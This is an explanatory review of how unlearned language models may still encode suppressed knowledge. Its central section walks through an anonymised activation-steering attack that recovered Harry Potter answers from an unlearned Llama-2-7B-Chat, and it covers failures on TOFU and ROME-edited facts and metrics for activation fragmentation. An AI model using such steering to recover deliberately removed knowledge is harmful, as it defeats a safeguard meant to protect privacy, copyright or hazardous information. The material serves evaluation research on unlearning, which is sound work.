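# Concept directions after unlearning, and how layer choice affects steering tests for suppressed concepts

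## What concept directions, unlearning and steering are

Machine unlearning methods make a trained language model stop producing knowledge of a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the usual motives in *Negative Preference Optimization*: privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, copyrighted text such as the Harry Potter novels, and the worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

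A model can stop answering questions about a subject and still encode the answers internally. Researchers look for these encoded answers by measuring concept directions, which are the directions in which the model's internal states shift when a given concept is present. They also steer the model by adding a concept direction back to its internal states as it runs, then check whether it gives the missing answers. Most of the evidence comes from open models with a few billion parameters and may not apply to much larger ones.

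### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds its result to the vector it received. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the step as

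r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

where r(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is what the layer contributes. This running vector, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written h from here on. After the last layer, a single matrix turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

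Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes can still be there twenty layers later, though later layers can also cancel or change it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that early layers carry mostly grammar and word sense, and that middle and later layers carry more abstract content, including some factual knowledge.

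### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Its modern form is the linear representation hypothesis. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do, and considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers.

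The transformer architecture gives some reason to expect at least some linear structure. Saurez and colleagues point out that parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, and they prove that any feature such a map can pick up must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the surrounding text. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced its final linear map with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear readout of the same hidden states reached about 20%. In the random seeds where the model arranged its numbers in a circle, the linear readout worked too. These results are decent support for the claim that linear readouts push models toward linear representations, but they come from a toy task and don't establish that a concept as diffuse as "Harry Potter" occupies one direction.

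Another complication is that a model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation, set out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is superposition, in which features share the space as directions that are not at right angles to each other. As a result, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the concept. For example, a "Harry Potter" direction might be partly a "fiction" direction or a "British boarding school" direction.

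The simplest estimate is the difference in means. One runs the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

μ⁺ is the average hidden state with the concept, and μ⁻ is the average without it. Braun used pairs of prompts that ended in opposite answers. For example, both prompts in a pair might offer ten dollars now or a hundred in a week, with one ending in the impatient choice and the other in the patient one. Averaging the differences over 250 pairs per behaviour gave a direction for each of 36 behaviours. Studies of unlearning often subtract the hidden state for the same question with the names that reveal the concept replaced, which gives an anonymised difference vector.

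A linear probe estimates a direction by classification. In its common logistic form it computes

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

where w·h multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the products. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that best fit labelled examples. The weights also define a direction, but usually not the same one as the difference in means. Picture two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side at a slant: their shadows on the line between their centres can overlap heavily while a slanted boundary separates them cleanly. In Braun's data the behaviours that steered poorly looked much like this, with heavy overlap along the difference in means and very little along the probe's direction.

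The two estimates have an exact connection. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the class means are equal. Convex losses include the ones people normally use to train linear probes, so whenever the difference in means is not zero, some linear probe does better than guessing.

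*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also warns that a linear probe can score above chance on AUROC even when the classes have equal means. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Suppose every text without the concept scores 0, while texts with it score 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

To compare two directions a and b, researchers use cosine similarity:

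cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Two vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. Hidden states are far from random and share large components, so a high cosine between two whole hidden states may largely reflect those shared components.

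A low cosine between two concept directions is not conclusive either. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt and found that the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The styles still worked about equally well on average, and mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer with each style.

### Steering

Steering replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer by

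h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. If v is a difference in means and α is 1, steering moves the average hidden state without the concept exactly onto the average with it. Nothing in the model's weights changes.

How well steering works varies a great deal. In Braun's experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering shifted answers in the intended direction on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of test questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors averaged to get v pointed the same way. This suggests that steering with an average of scattered vectors will be a weak test of unlearning.

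The effect of steering depends on its strength as well as its direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward various personas and modelled the effect as a shift in the persona's log odds that adds to the evidence in the prompt. Probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, so the same increase in strength can do almost nothing far from the tipping point and flip the answer near it. Their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out answer probabilities. If a steering test finds no effect at one coefficient, that coefficient may therefore have been too small, though Braun notes that very large coefficients degrade the text.

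Some researchers doubt that concept directions represent concepts. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that these directions reflect the probability structure of the model's own answers, and that they match a human label only to the extent that the label corresponds to that structure. If so, there is no reason to expect probing and steering to agree in general, and the paper reports cases where they disagree.

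### Unlearning

An unlearning problem starts with two collections of examples. The forget set holds the content that the model should lose, and the retain set holds content that it should keep. Many methods fine-tune the model on a combined loss, which Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write as

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets how heavily keeping counts against losing. The retain term is often the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model there.

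Gradient ascent is the oldest choice for the forget term. Training normally raises the probability p(y | x) that the model gives to the correct answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

L_GA = E[log p(y | x)]

with the average taken over the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no floor: as p approaches 0 its logarithm goes to minus infinity, and the updates keep pushing after the model has already lost the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, and watched the model's general usefulness drop to zero and its output turn to gibberish.

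Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, compares the current probability with p₀(y | x), the probability that the original model gave:

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)]

Once p is far below p₀, this loss flattens near zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio p/p₀. At the start of training, r and the weight are both 1. When the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight with β = 1 is about 0.02, so training has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.77, and as β goes to 0 the method becomes gradient ascent.

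Developers can also keep the forget-set questions, replace the true answers with "I don't know", a plausible falsehood or a random label, and train in the ordinary way. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the hidden states of the forget set at one chosen layer toward a random vector.

The forget terms in gradient ascent, NPO and training on replaced answers depend only on the model's outputs. Training can change any layer it is allowed to update, but these terms don't require it to remove information from the hidden states.

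### Suppression against erasure

Unlearning can suppress knowledge, so that the model still encodes it but stops stating it, or erase it, so that the model no longer encodes it. To test which had happened, Xu and colleagues unlearned arXiv abstracts and GitHub code from Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using six methods, and then retrained it. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set, initially 78.9%, by 1 to 21 points. After unlearning with a gradient-ascent variant, one round of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to about 77%. They take such quick recovery as a sign of suppression. The fine-tuning used the forget set itself, though, so some of the recovery could be relearning, and recovery was slower when they fine-tuned on other data.

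Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how complete suppression can coexist with full retention. They consider the last hidden state R and the matrix W that turns it into logits. Suppose that a secret S shifts R along some direction v by an amount μ that depends on S, on top of Gaussian noise with variance τ². Suppose also that multiplying v by W gives nearly the same number for every token in the vocabulary, with a deviation of at most ε. Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so movement along v hardly affects the output token Z. They obtain, with C for the text so far,

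I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²) and I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and N(μ) measures how widely μ spreads. With ε at zero the output reveals nothing about S, and the hidden state can reveal as much as one likes. The theorem shows that this arrangement is possible. Whether real unlearning methods produce it is an empirical matter. It also concerns only the last hidden state: a direction that has no effect there could still have one if someone added it earlier, where the layers above might convert it into something that W does pick up.

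### Four ways a direction can survive

"The direction survives unlearning" can mean at least four things, and the studies in this field do not all measure the same one.

- Readability: a probe trained afresh on the unlearned model can still tell whether the concept is present.
- Orientation: the direction measured after unlearning points the same way as the one measured before, so that their cosine is near 1.
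- Agreement: difference vectors from different questions about the concept still point the same way as one another. When they scatter, the concept is fragmented.
- Effect: adding the direction to the residual stream changes what the model outputs, ideally toward the missing answers.

A concept can stay readable after unlearning even if its direction changes, as an invented model with only two numbers in its hidden state shows. Before unlearning, texts about the concept sit close to (1, 0) and other texts close to (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0). After unlearning, the two groups sit close to (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). A new probe that uses the second number sorts every text correctly, so readability is perfect. But the cosine between the old and new directions is 0, because 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. The old direction now gives every text a score near 0 and no longer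 separates the groups. An auditor could therefore report either that the concept was gone or that nothing had been lost, depending on whether they reused the old probe or trained a new one.

The individual difference vectors can disagree even when the concept is readable. For example, suppose two questions about the concept have hidden states (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1), and their anonymised versions have (−1.5, −1) and (1.5, −1). The second coordinate still perfectly separates the original questions from the anonymised ones, and the average difference is still (0, 2). But the individual difference vectors are (3, 2) and (−3, 2), and their cosine is about −0.38.

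The effect of steering depends on how the later layers use each number, which none of these measurements measure. If the later layers still produce the answer when the first number is large, adding the old direction (2, 0) brings the answer back, even though texts about the concept no longer differ from other texts in that number on average. The concept can also be perfectly readable from the two numbers when the later layers use neither of them, in which case no amount of steering will change the output.

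A real model also seems to recall memorised text mostly without using the direction that a probe reads. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to tell passages that a model had memorised from paraphrases that it had not, and tested them on passages not used to train the probes. From the probes' accuracy they subtracted a baseline, the accuracy of the same kind of probe at telling two unmemorised paraphrases apart. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, this gap was 0.643 at the layer where it peaked. When they removed the probe's direction from the residual stream at that layer, the gap fell to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised text, whose log-probability dropped by at most 0.116 per token.

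Rupa and Andy also found that a readout can reverse. In the two-number model, this would mean that the concept's difference goes from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) and the old probe gets every text wrong. Flipping the probe's answers would then recover every label, so an accuracy of 0% would not mean the concept had been erased. After they trained models to shrink the difference along the probe's direction, new probes scored below chance on held-out passages while the classes stayed separable. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

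*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. Whether a rotated concept counts as preserved therefore depends on the claim. If rotated spaces count as the same, the concept in the two-number model is intact. But they clearly aren't the same for someone who wants to steer with the old direction.

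### Reading, steering and unlearning layers

The reading layer is where one measures a direction or trains a probe, and the steering layer is where one adds a vector. The unlearning layer is where the unlearning method changes hidden states, if it targets a specific layer. RMU does, but gradient ascent, NPO and replaced answers do not.

How much unlearning appears to have changed a model can depend on which layer is measured. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the hidden states of the same input before and after unlearning. Their cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply. Measuring only an early layer would therefore suggest that unlearning had done almost nothing inside the model, while measuring near the end would show a large change. Because the comparison used whole hidden states, it doesn't show whether the concept's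 own direction had turned at the early layers. A small component could rotate there without changing the whole state much.

Steering adds a second choice, which is the layer at which to add the vector. Braun measured and added each vector at layer 13, but the two layers can differ. Earlier work that Braun reviews found that a vector has much less effect when it is added far from the layer where it was measured. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of reading and steering layer, and the coefficient can vary as well. If a steering test fails, the concept may be gone, or the experimenter may have picked a pair of layers at which steering doesn't work.

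The position of the layers that unlearning alters affects both probing and steering. Layers below the lowest altered one produce the same hidden states as before, so a probe there will find the concept unchanged. A steering vector added below the altered layers has to pass through them, while one added above them passes only through layers that training left unchanged.

### The missing comparison

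All of these measurements need a baseline, and the natural one is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define unlearning this way, so that the unlearned model should behave like one trained on the retain set alone. The baseline would show how much readability, agreement and steering effect to expect from a model that never learned the concept. That amount isn't zero, because a question about Quidditch, for example, contains unusual words that a probe can pick out even in a model that wasn't trained on the novels.

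In Rupa and Andy's controls, probes told two unmemorised paraphrases apart with an accuracy of about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B, where chance is 0.5. Even a Pythia-70M with random weights had an average memorisation gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. The random model's gap was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, while the trained model's gap peaked at the fourth.

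The orientation of a concept direction, however, is more usefully compared with its orientation in the same model before unlearning. Two models trained separately from scratch need not use the same coordinates, so a raw cosine between their directions means little.

Researchers rarely have the retrained model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) write that producing one would take a great deal of computing power, a corpus of billions of tokens that provably leaves the concept out, and an institution able to pay for both. They use invented subjects instead. The authors in the TOFU benchmark are fictional, so a model that has not trained on the benchmark cannot know about them, and all ten models tested answered 0% of the TOFU questions correctly. This gives a sample of real ignorance, but about different subjects, and the TOFU questions differ from those about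 Harry Potter in more than whether the model knows the answers.

Using invented authors also makes it practical to run something close to the ideal comparison. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all 200 biographies and then make it unlearn some of them, fine-tune another copy only on the rest, and compare the two. However, the model learns these biographies in a short, late round of training, so it may store them differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in its original corpus.

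## Steering a model that had unlearned Harry Potter

The anonymised difference vector comes from *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper by Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues. They used it to get answers out of a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. The vector worked well for this but failed on two narrower kinds of knowledge.

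Earlier researchers counted an attack on an unlearned model as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere among many candidates. Such an attack is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues tried to make the right answer the most common one, so that anyone could find it by sampling many answers and counting how often each appeared.

### The unlearned model

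They attacked a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, had trained to forget the novels. That training also relied on replacing names. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". This produced about 1,500 pairs. They ran the original model on the text with the substitutes and recorded its next-token predictions, as an estimate of what a model that had never seen the books would predict. Then they trained the model to make those predictions when it read the original text.

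Substitution alone did not work well enough, so they also trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down any token that this copy favoured. With z_sub for the logits on the substituted text and z_copy for the copy's logits on the original text, the training label was the token with the highest value of

z_sub − 5 max(0, z_copy − z_sub)

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of synthetic discussion about them. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the novels, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks dropped only slightly. Eldan and Russinovich still found a few leaks, such as the model including Hogwarts when they asked it for famous fictional schools.

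They said their goal was to break the link between "Harry Potter" and things like "magic" or "Hogwarts", rather than to remove the name itself. The model's wrong answers fit that goal. In an example from *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), which attacked the same model by other means, the model said Harry's two best friends were Sarah and Tom, then started writing computer code.

### Anonymised activation steering

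The attack starts from a plain question, such as "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" Seyitoğlu and colleagues replaced the names that point to Harry Potter. They chose substitutes for first names by hand and used GPT-4 for harder cases, such as places and institutions. They used 5 to 25 substitutes per name. If a question contained several names, they made a version for every combination of substitutes.

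They put each version into the model's chat format and added the beginning of an answer, so that the next token ought to be the first token of the missing keyword. At that point they recorded the hidden states and computed

S_ℓ(Q) = A_ℓ(Q) − (1/N) Σ A_ℓ(Q*_n)

where A_ℓ(Q) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for the original question and the sum runs over its N anonymised versions. Finally they ran the model on the original question and added twice this vector just before the last layer. They did this only while the model generated the first token of its answer, and let it write the rest unsteered. They cite earlier work showing that the first token has a large effect on what follows.

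To do this, an attacker needs only some idea of which names reveal the subject, not the original model or the answer. Each question also gets its own vector in what is called the local setting. The global setting instead averages the vectors of all the questions and uses that average for every question. The researchers preferred the local setting because a real attacker may not have a set of questions to average over.

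A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose we ignore what the last layer adds and the rescaling before the output matrix. The logits are then a linear function of the hidden state, and steering with a coefficient of 2 changes them from z to

z + 2(z − z̄)

where z̄ is the average of the logits for the anonymised questions. Say the unlearned model gives "Ron" a logit of 4 with the real names and 1 with the substitutes, and gives "Tom" a logit of 6 either way. Without steering, "Tom" is about seven times as likely as "Ron". With steering, "Ron" rises to 4 + 2×3 = 10 and "Tom" stays at 6, so "Ron" becomes about 55 times as likely.

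In this picture, steering so late in the model can only magnify a preference that is already there. It also does roughly the opposite of the unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to treat the real names as it would treat substitutes, and the steering vector enlarges any remaining difference between the two.

### The Harry Potter result

Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested the model with 62 "who" and "what" questions, which they wrote with GPT-4 based on the question set from *Soft Prompt Threats*. They picked questions that the original Llama-2 model answered easily, so that a wrong answer after unlearning would not just mean the model had never known the answer.

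For each question they sampled 2,000 answers of at most ten tokens, drawing each token from the 40 most likely at a temperature of 2. This temperature halves every logit before the softmax, so a token that was a hundred times less likely than another becomes only ten times less likely. Answers the model would rarely give in normal use therefore appear much more often, with or without steering.

Steering made the correct keyword more frequent for many questions, sometimes by a lot, and slightly less frequent for a few. But a rare keyword can still be the most common candidate, and a keyword that becomes more frequent can still be less common than a wrong one. The study therefore scored each sampled answer by the frequency of its most common word, ignoring stop words such as "the". If "Ron" appears in 300 of the 2,000 answers and "Tom" in 200, then "Ron Weasley" scores 300 and "Tom" scores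 200. The study's steering AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The original model had an AUC of 0.98. Steering raised the unlearned model's AUC from 0.75 to 0.92, which closes about three quarters of the gap. Since chance is 0.5, the 0.75 means that word counts already revealed a fair amount of information before steering. This agrees with the leaks Eldan and Russinovich found.

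An AUC of 0.92 does not mean steering recovered 92% of the answers. The authors plot one curve per condition, which suggests they pooled the answers to all 62 questions. Suppose there were only two questions, and the model gave the right name in 1,000 of its 2,000 answers to the first and never to the second. If every wrong word appeared fewer than 1,000 times on each question, every correct answer would outrank every wrong one, and the AUC would be 1 even though the second question had no correct answers.

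The study also reports no controls using a random vector of the same length or a model that had never learned about Harry Potter, which makes the result harder to interpret. Steering such a model toward the wizarding theme might also make it produce more wizarding names, some of which would be right. Still, a jump from 0.75 to 0.92 on questions this specific is hard to attribute to theme alone, so the unlearned model probably still encoded a good deal about the novels.

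### Fictitious authors and edited facts

The method did not carry over to *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of invented authors. The benchmark has 20 question-answer pairs for each author, and its smallest forget set covers two authors. Seyitoğlu and colleagues used 40 questions about two authors. They started from a version of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, that Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned on the authors' biographies, and used the benchmark's own code to unlearn the two authors. Seyitoğlu and colleagues do not say which of the code's several unlearning methods they used.

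The original TOFU answers are full sentences, so a keyword was extracted from each, and the model could write up to 50 tokens. For almost every question, steering left the keyword's frequency unchanged or lowered it. Some frequencies fell, so the unlearned model must have been producing some of the right keywords before steering. Steering therefore can't have failed because there was nothing left to amplify.

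The third test used ROME, which changes one of a model's weight matrices so that the model gives a new, false answer about a single fact, such as a person's nationality. The edited model was GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the test used 20 questions from CounterFact, a dataset of such facts. Many of the answers were a single token, so for those the test directly measured the probabilities of the 40 most likely next tokens.

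They show results for two prompts, one about Go Hyeon-jeong's mother tongue and one about Tapio Kantanen's citizenship. In both cases, steering made the false answer that ROME had inserted less likely and spread the probability more evenly over other tokens, but it did not bring back the true answer. The true answers were among the top tokens, but the authors attribute this to the names themselves, since a model can guess that someone named Go Hyeon-jeong speaks Korean without knowing who she is.

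Steering weakened the false answer, which is a little odd. In the edited model, the hidden state for the edited name should make the false answer more likely than the states for other names do. Adding the difference between them late in the model should then strengthen the false answer, for the same reason that it strengthened "Ron" above. The paper doesn't address this, and it shows only two prompts, so it is hard to tell how general the effect was.

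### Does the breadth of the subject explain the difference?

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that whether steering works depends on how broad the subject is. A model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through their school, their adventures and their dialogue, and it has seen those connections in books, scripts, articles and blog posts. The researchers propose that unlearning cuts the links between these elements, and that steering toward the general subject restores enough of them for the model to reach the answer. Knowledge of a TOFU author's birthplace comes from only a simple sentence or two, so steering has no network of links to restore.

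The idea is plausible, and other work gives it some indirect support. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking about Harry Potter in Russian made a model produce facts from the novels after it had supposedly unlearned them. One would expect this if the model had many routes to the same knowledge and training had blocked only some of them.

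But the three experiments can't isolate breadth, because nearly everything else changed along with it.

| | Harry Potter | TOFU | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Phi-1.5 | GPT2-XL |
| Source of the knowledge | Original training | Brief fine-tuning | Original training |
| Unlearning method | Training on generic predictions | Not named | Editing one fact at a time |
| Questions | 62 | 40 | 20 |
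| Main measure | AUC from word frequencies | Keyword frequency | Next-token probabilities |
| Effect of steering | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 | Frequency mostly unchanged or lower | False answer weakened, true one not restored |

The unlearning method, rather than the breadth of the subject, may explain the result. The Harry Potter model learned to treat real names like their substitutes, and the steering vector enlarges the difference between the two. ROME instead writes a new answer into the weights. The method also mattered in later results. Peleg and colleagues varied only the unlearning method, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Harry Potter throughout. Their steering AUC, which measures how well answer-word frequencies separate steered from unsteered runs, ranged from 0.500 to 0.769. Breadth can't account for that spread because the subject was the same each time.

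Another possible explanation is that the model learned the TOFU data late, through fine-tuning. Following the benchmark's procedure, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) used only five passes over the invented biographies, whereas Harry Potter appears throughout Llama-2's original training data.

How distinctive the answers are may also affect whether steering works. Many answers about Harry Potter are names that hardly occur outside the novels, such as "Hermione" or "Quidditch", so a push toward the subject is also a push toward the answers. The TOFU biographies cover birthplaces, birth years, genres and parents' professions. A vector that stands for one invented author should not favour "dentist" over "florist" unless the model still links that author to the right profession. This could be called a form of breadth, but it leads to a different prediction: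 steering should fail on Harry Potter questions with ordinary answers, such as the month of Harry's birthday, and work better on TOFU questions with unusual ones.

Steering vectors computed for individual examples can be unreliable for other reasons. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a paper about extracting personal data, describes several ways of computing a separate direction for each example, and none had a consistent effect. A failure on private facts about one person may therefore come from a noisy vector. Steering can work on narrow facts, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports that another kind of vector reversed much of the suppression of TOFU facts.

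A better test would hold the model and the unlearning method fixed and vary only the subject. Part of this was already possible, because Eldan and Russinovich had also unlearned Harry Potter from a version of Phi-1.5, after mixing the novels into its training data, and reported very similar results. Steering that model would have removed one of the differences between the Harry Potter and TOFU tests. Steering a copy of Phi-1.5 fine-tuned without the two TOFU authors would have shown how often the right keywords appear by chance.

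### Layer and coefficient

Seyitoğlu and colleagues write that they tried different coefficients, different layers and several layers at once to find the best setting. They report the Harry Potter scores for only one combination, a coefficient of 2 applied just before the last layer. The reported results therefore don't show which layer matters, or whether the 0.92 depends on this particular setting. They also don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose the setting, so the score may be somewhat optimistic.

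The missing results matter even more for the failures. A vector added just before the last layer can act through only one layer. It can strengthen an answer that the model has nearly produced, but it can hardly trigger the retrieval of a fact, which would normally happen in earlier layers. If the unlearned Phi-1.5 still encoded an author's birthplace but no longer retrieved it, steering just before the last layer would probably fail to recover it, while steering at an earlier layer might succeed.

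## How activation fragmentation is measured

Seyitoğlu and colleagues used anonymised difference vectors to steer a model. Peleg and colleagues compare the vectors with one another instead, without generating any text. They expect vectors from different questions about a subject to point the same way if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. They call the degree of scatter "activation fragmentation".

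Peleg and colleagues reason that a question and its anonymised version share grammar and phrasing, so subtracting one's hidden state from the other's leaves mainly what the names contribute. In a model with knowledge of the novels, "Hogwarts" and "Quidditch" should both push the hidden state toward Harry Potter. Unfamiliar names share no subject, so the differences should be mostly noise. If this is right, an auditor could check an unlearned model with only two runs per question, one on the original and one on the anonymised version. They first tested the idea on models that had not unlearned anything, comparing a subject familiar to the models with one that should be unfamiliar.

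### The scores

Each input is a question followed by its answer. A fixed table of substitutes replaces the names in both, and each question has only one anonymised version in this test. Peleg and colleagues average the hidden states over all tokens before subtracting.

Their first score is Gram-matrix entropy. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, had used a family of such entropies to measure how compressed a model's hidden states are at each layer. Peleg and colleagues take one member of the family and apply it to difference vectors. If the rows of a matrix Z are the vectors, then

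K = ZZᵀ / tr(ZZᵀ) and S₂ = −log₂ tr(K²)

ZZᵀ is the Gram matrix, which contains the dot product of every pair of vectors, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue of K is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. S₂ is −log₂ of the sum of the squares of these shares. It is 0 when all the vectors lie along one line, and log₂ n when n equally long vectors are all at right angles to each other. One can read 2 to the power S₂ as an effective number of directions.

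The other main scores work on averages. Peleg and colleagues split the questions at random into ten batches of nine or ten, average the difference vectors in each batch, and rescale each average to length 1. This gives ten batch directions. With c for the average cosine between two of them, and q for the average squared cosine, the scores are

AUSS_L2 = 2 − 2c

AUSS_cos² = 1 − q

centroid norm = √((1 + 9c)/10)

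AUSS stands for Activation Uniformity Scatter Score. AUSS_L2 is the average squared distance between pairs of batch directions, and the centroid norm is the length of the average of all ten directions. Aligned directions give AUSS scores near 0 and a centroid norm near 1. Ten directions at right angles give an AUSS_L2 of 2, an AUSS_cos² of 1 and a centroid norm of 0.32. AUSS_L2 and the centroid norm both depend only on c, the average cosine similarity between pairs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation, as the paper acknowledges.

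Averaging within batches makes weak alignment look strong. If m equally long vectors in each batch all have cosine r with one another and with those in other batches, two batch averages have a cosine of

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and ten vectors per batch, this comes to 0.71. The batch scores can therefore suggest a tight cluster even when the difference vectors for any two questions are only weakly aligned.

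### From entropy to distance

For vectors of length 1, S₂ and the average squared cosine q carry exactly the same information. Every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is then 1, and the other entries are the cosines. The squares of all the entries add up to n + n(n − 1)q, and dividing by n² gives

S₂ = −log₂[(1 + (n − 1)q)/n]

Peleg and colleagues then prove two theorems that relate the spread of the eigenvalues to D², the average squared distance between two of the vectors. The first uses the effective rank R, which is the sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest one:

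D² ≥ 2 − 2/R

R is always at least 2 to the power S₂/2, so a high entropy forces the vectors apart. The second theorem gives an upper limit:

D² ≤ (2n/(n − 1)) (1 − 2^(−S₂))

This result also requires that no two vectors have a negative cosine. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average cosine must be at least q.

Suppose there are four unit vectors and every pair has the same cosine. The two theorems then give these limits:

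| Cosine of every pair | S₂ | Lower limit on D² | Actual D² | Upper limit on D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.98 |

Reversing two of the four vectors in the first row doesn't change the squared cosines, so S₂ is still 0.45, but four of the six pairs now have a cosine of −0.8. The average squared distance rises to 2.53, far above the limit of 0.72. Low entropy means only that the vectors lie near a common line, and they can still point in opposite directions along it.

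Peleg and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that every question about a known concept shifts the hidden state toward that concept. But the test is supposed to determine whether this happens. The theorems are pure geometry, so they would also hold for vectors that had nothing to do with knowledge.

The theorems also require vectors of equal length, but the paper's main entropy score is a version of S₂ that uses the raw difference vectors. Four vectors at right angles with lengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an S₂ of about 0.08, because nearly all of the total squared length comes from the longest one. This may explain why Llama-2-13B had much lower entropies than the other models (1.6 for the known subject and 2.1 for the unknown one) even though the average cosines between its difference vectors were unremarkable. The paper also reports a version with rescaled vectors, which avoids this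 problem.

### The test on ten models

Peleg and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: four Qwen, two Gemma and four Llama. They used 96 question-answer pairs about the Harry Potter novels for the known subject and 100 pairs from TOFU for the unknown one.

The individual difference vectors were less fragmented for Harry Potter, the known subject, than for TOFU, the unknown one, but even the Harry Potter vectors were only modestly aligned. The average cosine between two vectors ranged across models from 0.12 to 0.33 for Harry Potter and from 0.04 to 0.13 for TOFU. In Llama-2-7B, S₂ was 3.81 for Harry Potter and 4.54 for TOFU, or about 14 and 23 effective directions. Complete scatter would have given more than 80.

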